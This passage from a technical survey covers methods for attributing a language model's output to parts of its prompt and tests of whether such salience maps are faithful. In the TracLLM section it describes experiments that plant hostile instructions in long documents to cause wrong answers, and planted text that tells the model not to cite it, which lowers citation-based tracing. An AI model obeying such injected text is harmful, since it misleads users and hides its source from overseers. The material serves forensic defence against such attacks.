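The hit ratio can fall even when the attribution map is no worse. Suppose a prompt has 100 relevant tokens, and each scores 20 times as much as an irrelevant one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the hit ratio is 2,000 / (2,000 + 900), or 69%. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, it is 2,000 / (2,000 + 9,900), or 17%. The ranking is perfect in both cases, so a developer who looked at the 100 highest-scoring tokens would see exactly the relevant ones.

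For *m* relevant tokens in a prompt of *N*, where a relevant token scores *r* times as much as an irrelevant one on average, the general formula is

hit ratio = m·r / (m·r + N − m)

The row for equal scores gives the share of relevant tokens, so one can calculate *r* from the published figures. For AT2 on Mistral, *r* rises from 3.3 at 1,000 tokens to 8.2 at 10,000. On average, AT2 therefore separated relevant from irrelevant text better in the longer prompt, although its hit ratio fell from 20% to 6%. On LLaMA-2, *r* rises from 3.3 to 5.7 at 2,000 tokens, then drops to 3.7 at 4,000, near the model's context limit. Gradient norm was weak at both lengths on Mistral, with an *r* of about 1.5 at 1,000 tokens and 1.6 at 10,000.

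Averages can hide a bad ranking, because a few filler tokens may still score highly. Zhang and colleagues show an AT2 map of a 1,000-token prompt with dark patches on punctuation and common words like "the" in the irrelevant text. This map is better evidence of a fault than the hit ratio, but it covers only one prompt.

The hit ratio can also be too high. It counts the system prompt as relevant, so a map with 80% of its score on an attention sink at the start would have a hit ratio of at least 80% without locating the password. A method that favoured recent tokens would also get a higher hit ratio because the question is at the end.

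Another of their experiments depends only on the order of the scores. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and checked whether the model still answered correctly. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B was right 80% of the time using gradient norm, compared with 46% when every token had the same score, which made the order of removal arbitrary. With 95% removed, accuracy was 10% for gradient norm, 36% for AT2 and 51% for ABO. So gradient norm ranked tokens much better than chance on these prompts, even though its hit ratios look nearly random.

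A developer can't conclude much from an instruction receiving 2% of the total attribution score in a 10,000-token prompt, because that could be the highest share of any sentence.

### Attention bias optimization

ABO came from an experiment with three contradictory passwords in one prompt. The model answered with the first, "Yin". Zhang and colleagues then added a bias to the model's attention to the sentence with the second password, "Vin". As they increased the bias, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to 40%, and the model's answer eventually changed.

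ABO gives every input token *j* its own bias αⱼ, which it adds to the similarity between query and key before the softmax:

qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + αⱼ

All heads and layers share the same bias for a token. An optimiser then looks for the biases that minimise

−log p(target | prompt, α) + λ · Σⱼ σ(αⱼ)

The first part rewards biases that make the target more probable. The second part, where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, penalises high biases, so only tokens that help the target should end up with them. The biases serve as the scores. The search takes 50 to 200 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, so ABO takes about as much compute as integrated gradients with many points. It also needs open weights.

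In the single-password test, ABO's hit ratio was between 7.5 and 25 percentage points higher than the best existing method's, depending on the model and the length. At 10,000 tokens, ABO still gave about 85% of the score to irrelevant text. But a relevant token scored about 25 times as much as an irrelevant one, which is close to the arithmetic example above and would be very useful for locating the relevant text.

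Softmax depends only on differences between its inputs, so subtracting the same number from every bias shrinks the penalty without changing the model's output. The formula as written therefore has no single best solution, and the scores depend partly on where the search starts and stops. Zhang and colleagues start from random biases and acknowledge that results vary between runs.

ABO also identifies tokens that would make the target more likely if the model attended to them more. An overlooked word could therefore score highly for the correct answer, even though the model's actual output hardly depended on it. This may be what a developer wants to know when debugging. In one problem, 20% of the students in a dance class take contemporary dance and 25% of the remaining students take jazz. The model calculated 25% of the whole class, and an attention bias on "remaining" corrected the answer.

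Such biases fixed 45 of 50 mathematics errors, but the researchers had selected errors caused by misreading and picked the words by hand, so this doesn't test whether ABO would have found those words. At least one published case is doubtful, because in the question as printed, a quarter of the jelly beans in a jar is 750. The model's original answer of 3,000 was therefore correct, and the bias changed it to 4,000.

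### Adding up token scores

Tools that combine token scores into scores for sentences or paragraphs can either add them up or average them.

Adding up token scores favours long segments. Suppose an instruction has 10 tokens that score 0.08 each, and a background paragraph has 200 tokens that score 0.01 each. The totals are 0.8 and 2, so the background ranks first. The AT2 results for Mistral suggest this problem is realistic at 10,000 tokens. If each token of a 20-token secret message scored eight times as much as a filler token, any filler passage of more than 160 tokens would have a higher total than the message.

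Averaging ranks the instruction first in this example, but it favours short segments in others. If four key words in a 40-token instruction score 0.3 each and the other 36 tokens score 0.01 each, the instruction averages 0.039, and a one-word heading with a score of 0.05 would rank above it. Short segments also have noisier averages, so in a prompt with hundreds of headings and list items, some will rank highest by chance.

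A simple correction is to subtract the typical token score, such as the median, from every token's score before adding up the scores. With a median of 0.01, the short instruction gets 0.7, the background 0, the long instruction 1.16 and the heading 0.04. This is only a heuristic, but it removes the advantage that a long passage gets from length alone. Splitting the prompt into pieces of equal length has a similar effect, but it can cut an instruction in half.

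Negative scores cause a different problem when half of a paragraph supports the output and the other half opposes it, because the scores may cancel and make the paragraph look irrelevant. The signed total may correctly estimate the effect of deleting the whole paragraph, but a developer would probably want to edit only half of it. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* therefore separately measures the overall size of each reasoning segment's token scores and how consistent their direction is.

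### Searching from large groups to single passages

Deleting a whole passage and measuring the effect avoids the need to combine token scores. To reduce the number of deletions, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, search from coarse to fine for the *K* passages that contributed most to an output:

1. Split the context in half, then split the halves, and continue until there are more than *K* groups.
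2. Score each group as if it were a single segment, for instance with leave-one-out or Shapley values.
3. Keep the *K* groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and return to step 2, until every group is a single passage.

With 200 passages and *K* = 5, the search begins with eight groups of 25 passages. It takes six rounds and at most 58 group scores, compared with 200 passage scores for a direct method. The number of scores grows logarithmically with the number of passages, so doubling the context length adds only one round.

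Once the search discards a group, it can't recover it. With leave-one-out, both copies of a duplicated instruction may drop out in the first round if they are in different groups, so Shapley values are safer. Wang and colleagues prove that, with exact Shapley values and a large enough *K*, the search finds every responsible passage if the output needs all of them or if any one of them is enough. A real prompt may fit neither case, for example when a failure requires one instruction plus either of two others.

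Wang and colleagues score each passage by averaging only the largest 20% of the amounts it adds across the random orders, rather than all of them. In the refund example, each of the two instructions adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its score would rise from 0.5 to 1. This helps find causes that depend on each other, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect. Finally, they run the search with several scoring methods and take each passage's highest score.

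In the main test, they inserted a hostile instruction at five random places in documents averaging 11,000 to 18,000 words. They split the documents into 100-word passages and used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the wrong answer. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Precision is the share of the five passages that contained the instruction.

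| Method | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, added up within passages | 0.06 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |
| Shapley values from 5 orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| ContextCite with 500 deletions | 0.72 | 411 |
| Shapley values from 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |

Gradient norm did about as well as picking passages at random, given that roughly six of the 112 contained the instruction. Summing the scores doesn't explain this result, because the passages were all the same length. Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction left four others.

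The method in the sixth row surprisingly matched TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. It gives the model one passage at a time, without the rest of the context, and measures how probable the wrong answer is. It did as well as TracLLM because each copy of the instruction could cause the wrong answer by itself. With only one copy, it found 84% of the hostile passages on average across three datasets, against 93% for TracLLM.

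Testing passages one at a time failed when the cause was split between two passages, one containing Bob's favourite phrase and the other an instruction to answer with it. On GPT-4o-mini, this method found 14% of the responsible passages, while TracLLM found 95%. A developer could reasonably test single passages first and run TracLLM, which is slower, only if none of them reproduces the failure.

Asking the model to cite the passages behind its answer takes even less compute. GPT-4o's citations had a precision of 0.74 on the same documents, but precision fell to 0.56 when the planted text included an instruction not to cite it. Ordinary prompts rarely contain such instructions, so citations may be more useful for debugging than for investigating an attack.

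TracLLM is too slow for interactive use, taking several minutes for each output even on data-centre hardware. Its speed advantage over Shapley values grows with prompt length, and at 40,000 words, Shapley values from 20 orderings took 18 times as long to compute. The planted passages caused the failures. When Wang and colleagues inserted three copies of the attack text in the MuSiQue documents and then removed the five passages that TracLLM found, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 3%. But, as in the ContextCite test, the planted cause was unusually strong, and a vague sentence that slightly changes the tone of a reply would probably be much harder to find.

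### Following credit through the reasoning

The problem behind the self-attribution fallacy is larger in long outputs, where the answer often depends on the prompt only through the model's written reasoning. If a model works out a total in its tenth sentence and repeats it in its last, an attribution map for the last sentence may assign high scores to the tenth sentence and almost none to the figures in the prompt.

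CAGE, a method from Walker and Ewetz, traces influence back through the reasoning. It can use any attribution method to score how much each earlier sentence influences each generated sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores of the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. These scores form a graph with arrows from earlier sentences to later ones. CAGE multiplies the scores along each path and adds the products.

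Suppose this produces the following scores for the analysis and recommendation in the quiche example:

| | User's preferences | Description of the dish | Worked example | Model's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Recommendation | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The description of the dish has no direct influence on the recommendation, but it gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 through the analysis. The worked example gets 0.1 directly and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 through the analysis, or 0.28 in total. With the 0.3 for the user's preferences, the credit adds up to 1 and all of it is now on the prompt. If *A* is the matrix of direct scores, the sum over all paths is

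A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because no sentence can influence an earlier one.

Building the graph need not take much compute. With teacher forcing, a developer can delete one sentence and measure the change in the log-probability of every later sentence in the same run. A prompt of 40 sentences with 20 sentences of reasoning would take about 60 runs.

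Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five attribution methods and compared each combination with the method's ordinary version, which adds up only direct scores. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons across two deletion measures, two datasets and two models, with an average improvement of 11%. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on mathematics problems, by 16% on average. The 80 results are not independent, because the comparisons share examples and the two measures overlap heavily. Some differences are also tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. The consistency is still impressive, and the gains were largest for methods that replace or mask text.

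The mathematics problems also mixed sentences known to matter with distractors that read "Unrelated sentence." CAGE spread its credit more evenly over the important sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons. All these tests used fairly short prompts, so the results are evidence about long reasoning more than about long prompts.

CAGE's scaling step assumes that earlier text fully explains each generated sentence. If the model recalls a date from its training, CAGE still distributes all the credit for that sentence over the prompt and the earlier reasoning. Setting negative scores to zero also removes from the map any instruction that worked against the output. Walker and Ewetz found that maps became less faithful without these two steps, because negative scores can make the totals unstable as they pass through the graph. A developer should therefore use the map as a guide to where information came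 from, and check the direct scores for signs that an instruction worked against the output.

### FlashTrace and DeltaTrace

CAGE works with sentences because a graph of single tokens would be very costly for long reasoning. FlashTrace, which Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, introduced, scores tokens but treats the whole answer as one target. An attention head sends a token's value vector *v*ⱼ to each target position *i*, multiplied by an attention weight λᵢⱼ. The vector is the same for every target position, so the total contribution is

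Σᵢ λᵢⱼ vⱼ = vⱼ · Σᵢ λᵢⱼ

The software can therefore add up the attention weights first and handle each vector once, even if the target has 5,000 tokens. To convert a contribution *z* into a score, FlashTrace measures how much the target's own vector *y* would shrink without it:

score = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

Here the norm is the sum of absolute values. For *y* = (3, 1), a contribution of (2, 0) scores 4 − 2 = 2, and a contribution of (−1, 0) scores zero because removing it would make the vector longer. The formula contains no logit or probability. Pan and colleagues note that the score measures how much of a token's information reaches the target, not the token's causal effect, so FlashTrace can't directly explain why the model ranked one token above another.

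After tracing the answer back to earlier tokens, FlashTrace does the same for the reasoning, weighting each reasoning token by the credit it received from the answer. If 10% of the answer's credit goes to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and 60% of the reasoning's credit then goes to the prompt, the prompt ends up with 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 64%. Another round, or hop, could trace the remaining 36%, but the main experiments stop after one.

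FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds for a 5,000-token output, while Information Flow Routes (IFR), an earlier method that scores one target token at a time, took more than 38 minutes. The prompt in this speed test had only 100 tokens. Most of the accuracy tests used prompts of 1,024 tokens. An additional test on questions about several documents used prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, and FlashTrace still outperformed IFR and AttnLRP at that length. That test also included wrong answers, which matter for debugging, whereas the main tests used only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

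The extra hop seems to contribute very little. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, FlashTrace scored 0.127 on RISE without it and 0.128 with it, where lower is better. On MAS, a related measure that also checks the size of the scores, it scored 0.209 without the hop and 0.205 with it. Pan and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but their results don't support this. The difference is small partly because the deletion test measures the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, which makes it a poor test of whether a map explains the answer alone. The test may also favour FlashTrace over the older methods, which explained only the answer.

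The motivating observation also has little support, since it comes from a pilot study of a single example. Pan and colleagues report that longer reasoning raised its share of the credit from about 80% to over 90%, and that reasoning cut the share of relevant prompt tokens in the top 10% from 26% to less than 10%.

The older methods, IFR and AttnLRP, did better in a later comparison. Liang and colleagues reused the released examples, including a task in which the model follows a value through a series of variable assignments. In the version with two steps and three parallel chains, FlashTrace recovered 72% of the relevant tokens, IFR 81% and AttnLRP 83%. Pan and colleagues had reported 70%, 14% and 21%. Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens of the passage itself, so the older methods may have scored lower before because tokens in the instructions or the template outranked relevant ones.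 If so, a developer could get much of the benefit by leaving instruction and template tokens out of the ranking, without tracing anything through the reasoning.

DeltaTrace, their own method, includes the reasoning in the target it explains. It runs the model once with the original prompt and once with all the tokens under study masked, then attributes the difference in the whole response's log-probability to those tokens. It uses the average slope between the two runs, whereas ordinary gradients use the slope at one point. In the saturation example, the average slope between 0 and 1 is 1, so the input gets its full score. The token scores keep their signs and add up to the measured difference, so a segment's total can be read as its share of that difference.

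On the variable-tracking tasks, DeltaTrace recovered 88% of the relevant tokens on average, compared with 79% for IFR and AttnLRP and 77% for FlashTrace. On 48 questions about several documents, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts for one more question than DeltaTrace did. An attribution map of the whole response also covers everything the model wrote before reaching its answer, including false starts that did not affect the answer.

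All three methods keep the reasoning fixed, but a model given an edited prompt will reason from scratch and may make the same mistake through different reasoning. A developer who suspects a passage can remove it, generate several new responses and compare only the final answers. This measures the passage's influence through the reasoning without tracing it, and works even on proprietary models whose reasoning is hidden.

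## Testing whether a salience map is faithful

Someone debugging a prompt can test a single guess about a failure by removing the suspected passage and rerunning the prompt. Most faithfulness tests check a whole salience map in much the same way, by removing the text it scores highest. The main difficulty is that almost any damage to a text changes a model's output, so a large change doesn't show on its own that the map picked out the right words.

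### Deletion and insertion curves

Two widely used tests began with image classifiers. To check an explanation of why a classifier recognises a goldfish, *RISE* (2018) removes pixels step by step, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots the probability of "goldfish" as a deletion curve. For the insertion curve, it starts from an empty image and restores the pixels in the same order. If the explanation is good, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early.

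The same tests work on the tokens of a prompt. Suppose a prompt has four groups of tokens, and the original output has a probability of 0.8. Removing the groups one by one in the map's order lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for an average of 0.30 including the original 0.8. Removing them in the reverse order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, for an average of 0.60. A lower average is better. The RISE scores for DeltaTrace and FlashTrace are averages of this kind.

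Removing tokens one at a time would take a separate run for each. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests attribution for models that read both images and text, instead divides the tokens into at most 20 groups. A curve then takes no more than 21 runs.

A method can beat a random order on the insertion curve but not on the deletion curve. Huang and Chan ran both tests, removing or restoring 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the model's answer flipped. On long film reviews with Llama, deleting tokens in gradient-norm order flipped the answer at an average rate of 0.168, slightly below the 0.177 for a random order, though more flips are better in this test. In the insertion test, where fewer flips are better, gradient norm scored 0.136 and the random order 0.172. Like many long prompts, a long review usually repeats itself, so a few words may be enough to restore the answer,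 while removing those words leaves plenty of other evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, introduced two scores that have since become standard. Both use the set *r* of tokens that an explanation picks out:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | only r)

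If the output has a probability of 0.9 with the full text, 0.3 without *r* and 0.8 with *r* alone, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better. Low sufficiency means the chosen tokens preserve most of the original probability, though some later versions reverse the scale. To score a whole ranking, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

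The two scores can diverge when a prompt repeats an instruction. In the example where "Answer with an apology and nothing else" appears twice, a map that finds only one copy has excellent sufficiency, because that copy alone produces the apology, but its comprehensiveness is close to zero, because the other copy still works. Comprehensiveness is usually more relevant for a developer who wants a behaviour to stop. Measuring it also damages the prompt less than measuring sufficiency, since keeping only the top 20% of a system prompt could easily remove the task description.

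DeYoung and colleagues also reported both scores for random rankings, averaged over ten runs. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and a sufficiency of 0.122. Random rankings had 0.034 and 0.122, so attention was practically no better than chance. LIME did much better, with 0.212 and 0.014. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) later compared six faithfulness measures. It found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency were best at favouring relatively faithful explanations over random ones, and recommended both.

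### How damaged text distorts the scores

Neither score separates the effect of losing information from the effect of damaging the text. If deleting any three sentences of a prompt lowers the output's probability from 0.9 to 0.4, every map gets a comprehensiveness score of 0.5, however bad the map is.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Someone tests an explanation of the model by replacing the word with a mask token. That token never appeared in training for the task, so the model's prediction for it, and therefore the test score, depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random numbers used to start training. Hase and colleagues solve this by also training the model on texts with most of their tokens removed,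 which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Developers can't normally retrain the model behind a product just to test a heatmap, and if they did, the heatmap would describe a slightly different model.

A model can even get high scores without a better explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) modifies a classifier to detect when a text has missing words and change its prediction accordingly. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2. The comprehensiveness score can therefore depend heavily on how the model treats text with missing words, although nobody debugging a prompt would make this change on purpose.

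Large language models complicate these tests further. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model may answer from memory once the relevant text is gone. It may also refuse to answer a garbled question, change its answer because of a missing comma, or answer differently on a second run. An answer from memory makes an important passage look irrelevant, while a refusal can make an irrelevant passage look important. Their paper is an opinion piece about the explanations models give of their own answers, but the objections apply equally to salience maps.

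### Replacing words with a counterfactual editor

One response is to replace the important words with other words that read naturally. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained a second language model, the editor, to do this. Their test runs as follows:

1. The attribution method ranks the tokens of a text, and the researchers mask the top 10%.
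2. The editor fills the gaps with words intended to change the classifier's answer to its second choice.
3. If the answer doesn't change, the researchers mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The fewer tokens the editor needs, the more faithful the attribution method.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also measured how unnatural the altered texts were. They calculated how improbable 200 original texts were under the model and set a limit that 99% of them stayed under. For an instruction-tuned Gemma with 2 billion parameters, replacing words in news articles with a mask token put 86% to 98% of the texts over this limit, depending on the attribution method used to choose the words. Plain deletion put 12% to 75% over it, and the editors mostly put about 5% over it. For a version of Gemma trained specifically on the task, every kind of replacement put less than 9% over the limit. Most developers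 use a general instruction-tuned model, so the higher percentages are more relevant to them.

The researchers got similar rankings of attribution methods with all three editors. When they deleted or masked tokens instead, the rankings for the instruction-tuned model agreed poorly. Some of the earlier disagreement about which method is most faithful could therefore come from the tests.

The attribution results were modest. On short film reviews, the editors flipped the instruction-tuned model's answer in 31% to 35% of cases when the words to edit were selected by gradient norm, and in 19% to 23% when they were selected at random. On the news articles, no method consistently beat random selection. But an editor can also flip an answer by writing something forceful in place of words that didn't matter, so the test partly measures where new words would be effective rather than which words the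 original answer depended on.

### ICE and its random controls

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, March 2026) proposed comparing every explanation with random sets of words of the same size, and repeating the comparison with more than one perturbation operator. Deletion removes the words outside the set. Retrieval infill replaces them with words from other texts, excluding any that would give away the answer. The map's chosen words and the random ones are tested under the same kind of damage, so general damage can no longer make a map look good.

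The score is the share of the original prediction that survives when only the chosen words stay intact:

retention = [s(chosen words) − s(empty)] / [s(full text) − s(empty)]

Here *s* is the model's score for its original answer, and *s*(empty) is that score when the prompt has the instruction but no text to classify. Subtracting *s*(empty) removes the model's prior bias toward one label.

Their example is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives "positive" a score of 0.78 with the full phrase and 0.50 with no text. Attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. Replacing them instead gives a score of 0.61 and a retention of 0.39.

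| | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score for "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Random sets beaten | 46 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

The win rate is the share of 50 random controls that retain less than the tokens selected using the map. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful when its win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful between 55% and 60%, and worse than random below 50%. They label the second result in the example weakly faithful, but its win rate of 68% is above their threshold for faithful. So in this example, changing the operator affects the strength of the evidence more than the verdict.

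Even the 92% result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Four of the 50 controls matched or beat the map, so their p-value formula, which Rauba and colleagues also use for shuffled answers, gives (1 + 4) / (1 + 50), or 0.098. For the 68% result, it gives 0.33. The phrase also has only ten possible word pairs, so most of the 50 random pairs would be repeats. The example explains the calculation well, but a developer working with very short texts would need to average over many of them, as the main experiment does.

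### Results on seven models

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient maps on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They used four English tasks: judging the sentiment of short film reviews, judging the sentiment of long ones, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (the e-SNLI dataset). For each model and task, they used 500 texts, cut off at 512 tokens, and kept the top 20% of tokens.

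When tested by deletion, the maps did worse than random in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method. Fourteen of these combinations used gradient maps and four used attention maps. In one case, Llama 3.1 classified a review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", and the gradient map picked out the word "a" and did worse than all 50 random controls.

The figure of 18 exaggerates the problem, because half of these cases had a win rate of at least 45%, which is probably too close to 50% to distinguish from chance, and only two were below 40%. However, only 23 of the 56 combinations passed the 60% threshold for a faithful map, 16 with attention and seven with gradients. Many of these maps seem to have been hardly better than random, and a few seriously misleading.

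Results with replacement were usually similar, but there were large exceptions. The table shows some of the win rates, in per cent.

| Model and task | Method | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, long reviews | attention | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, e-SNLI | attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long reviews | attention | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
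| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |

The fourth row has the largest gap, 44 percentage points. On this task, attention looks slightly better than the gradient with deletion but worse than random with replacement. But across the 28 attention comparisons, the median gap was only about 3 points, and switching operators moved the win rate across the 55% threshold in five of them. Deletion mostly gave higher win rates on short texts and lower ones on long reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review does more damage than filling the gaps.

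Neither operator is the single correct one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a set of changes to the input. The scores must predict the effects of those changes within some tolerance, and the changes must produce the kind of input the model saw in training. By this definition, a map can be faithful for one kind of change and not for another. For prompt debugging, the relevant changes are the edits a developer might make, which usually leave most of the prompt unchanged, whereas ICE's main test disturbs 80% of the tokens.

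Masks did much worse than either operator. In a smaller test on GPT-2, attention maps had a win rate of 60% with deletion and 13% with a mask token. Basu and Chakraborty left mask tokens out of the main experiment because models that generate text from left to right usually aren't trained with them.

They also compared the maps with the words that people had highlighted as reasons in e-SNLI. For three models, a map's agreement with the human highlights had no detectable correlation with its win rate, with all correlations below 0.04 in absolute value. With roughly 350 to 500 texts per sample, a true correlation below about 0.14 could have gone undetected, but a strong one is unlikely on this task. A developer who judges a map by whether it highlights sensible words therefore probably learns very little about its faithfulness.

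### Keeping the same number of words

Random controls are fair only if they keep as much text as the salience map does. ICE keeps the same number of tokens in both cases. Another family of tests, called soft metrics, didn't ensure that the amounts matched.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) introduced soft metrics to avoid removing whole blocks of text. Each token survives with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a token that scores 0.9 stays in nine out of ten samples. When a token drops out, the software sets its embedding to zero. In the version for text generation, the formulas are

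soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D_remove / D₀

where *D* measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from the original ones. D₀ is the distance with every token blanked out, D_keep the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, and D_remove the distance when they tend to go. If D₀ is 0.8 and D_keep is 0.6, soft sufficiency is 0.25. For both scores, higher is better.

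Huang and Chan noticed that a map with high scores everywhere keeps more text and so gets a better sufficiency score. A map that gives every token 0.5 keeps half the prompt on average, while a map with high scores on only a few tokens might keep a tenth. On long film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most attribution methods kept about 20.

| Method | Words kept | Soft sufficiency |
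|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Gradient norm | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which also kept many words. But on soft comprehensiveness, random scores got 0.005, in the same range as most methods, while Grad-ELLM got 0.013.

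Their correction raises all the scores in a map to the same power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here *m* is the number of tokens. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, which average 0.22. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.4. The order stays the same, and any other map adjusted to the same target would also keep 40% of the tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 targets from 5% to 95% and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

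When the number of words was equal, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on all three models tested, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama. No attribution method was clearly the best. Attention had the highest average on the 70B model, 0.619 compared with 0.510 for random scores, but was not among the top three on either smaller model.

Random scores did better on comprehensiveness. On the 70B model, they averaged 0.377, ahead of three of the seven attribution methods. Grad-ELLM had the best average on all three models, but on one of the smaller models its lead depended on a single question-answering dataset, BoolQ, where scores were several times larger than on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention would have had better averages on that model.

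The curves show a more serious problem for prompt debugging. On short film reviews with Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need a lot of context to do the task at all, or that the methods may misorder the very top tokens. The second explanation would matter more to a developer, who typically looks at only a few of the highest-scoring words. The test can't distinguish between the two explanations, and the detailed curves cover one dataset and one model.

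The uncorrected metrics are still in use. Pramanik and colleagues used them in 2026 to show that HETA was more faithful than nine other methods. In their main comparison, they included no random control and didn't report how many words each method kept, so it is hard to tell how much of HETA's large lead comes from better attribution.

### Prompts and models outside the tests

These experiments differ considerably from ordinary prompt debugging. ICE truncated its texts to 512 tokens, and its sentiment test changed the words of the review but kept the instruction to classify it. A system prompt consists largely of instructions, and removing one can change how the others work. Little work has tested whether a method that finds the important adjective in a review also finds the responsible instruction in a long prompt.

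Most of the tests also involve choosing a label. Huang and Chan included two free-text tasks, explaining characters' actions in short stories and continuing biographies. They measured changes in the next-token probabilities at every fifth token of the answer. This shows whether the prompt tokens affected the wording, but not why an answer omits a deadline or has an unsuitable tone.

Comparing whole answers is closer to what a developer needs. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* has the model write one new answer from the selected sentences alone and another from the prompt without them. It then checks whether the new answers support the same statements as the original, using random sentences as a control. However, models could still write plausible biographies from memory without the relevant sentences, which limited comprehensiveness.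 Word-matching methods also did better when the researchers measured embedding similarity instead, because the text these methods selected shared words with the answer.

The token-level tests don't cover the newest proprietary models. ICE tested models only up to 8 billion parameters, and Huang and Chan's largest model was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024. Basu and Chakraborty ran a version of their test on ten models through APIs, but it removed sentences from the models' written reasoning, not from the prompt. It still shows why random controls matter. Raw comprehensiveness and the win rate disagreed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those, the raw score was the favourable one. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama classified film reviews, the chosen reasoning steps had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 but beat only 20% of the random sets.

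### A check for a single prompt

The parts of these tests most useful to a developer are random controls of equal size and the use of two operators. Suppose a prompt has several hundred sentences, and a map ranks three of them as the most influential on a bad answer.

1. Use teacher forcing to get the log-probability of the bad answer with the full prompt.
2. Delete the three sentences together and measure how far the log-probability falls.
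3. Do the same for 50 random sets of three sentences, chosen from the rest of the prompt and about as long in total as the map's three.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, but replace the sentences instead of deleting them. Sentences of similar length from another prompt for the same application are a reasonable choice, as long as they have nothing to do with the failure.
5. Count how many of the 50 random sets the map's sentences beat with each operator.

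Suppose deleting the map's three sentences lowers the log-probability by 5, more than 48 of the 50 controls do, and replacing them lowers it by 4, more than 47 do. The map then highlights text that this answer depends on more than it depends on most of the prompt. If the map's sentences beat 48 controls with deletion but only 27 with replacement, the result depends on how the text was removed, and the developer has little reason to trust the map over a careful reading of the prompt.

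The controls should resemble the sentences they are compared with. An instruction will easily have more effect than random sentences from an unrelated retrieved article, so it is better to compare instructions with instructions and retrieved passages with other retrieved passages. Template tokens and attention sinks should stay in place throughout. If the developer has a better answer, the contrast between it and the model's answer is a more useful target, because it leaves out damage that makes both answers less likely.

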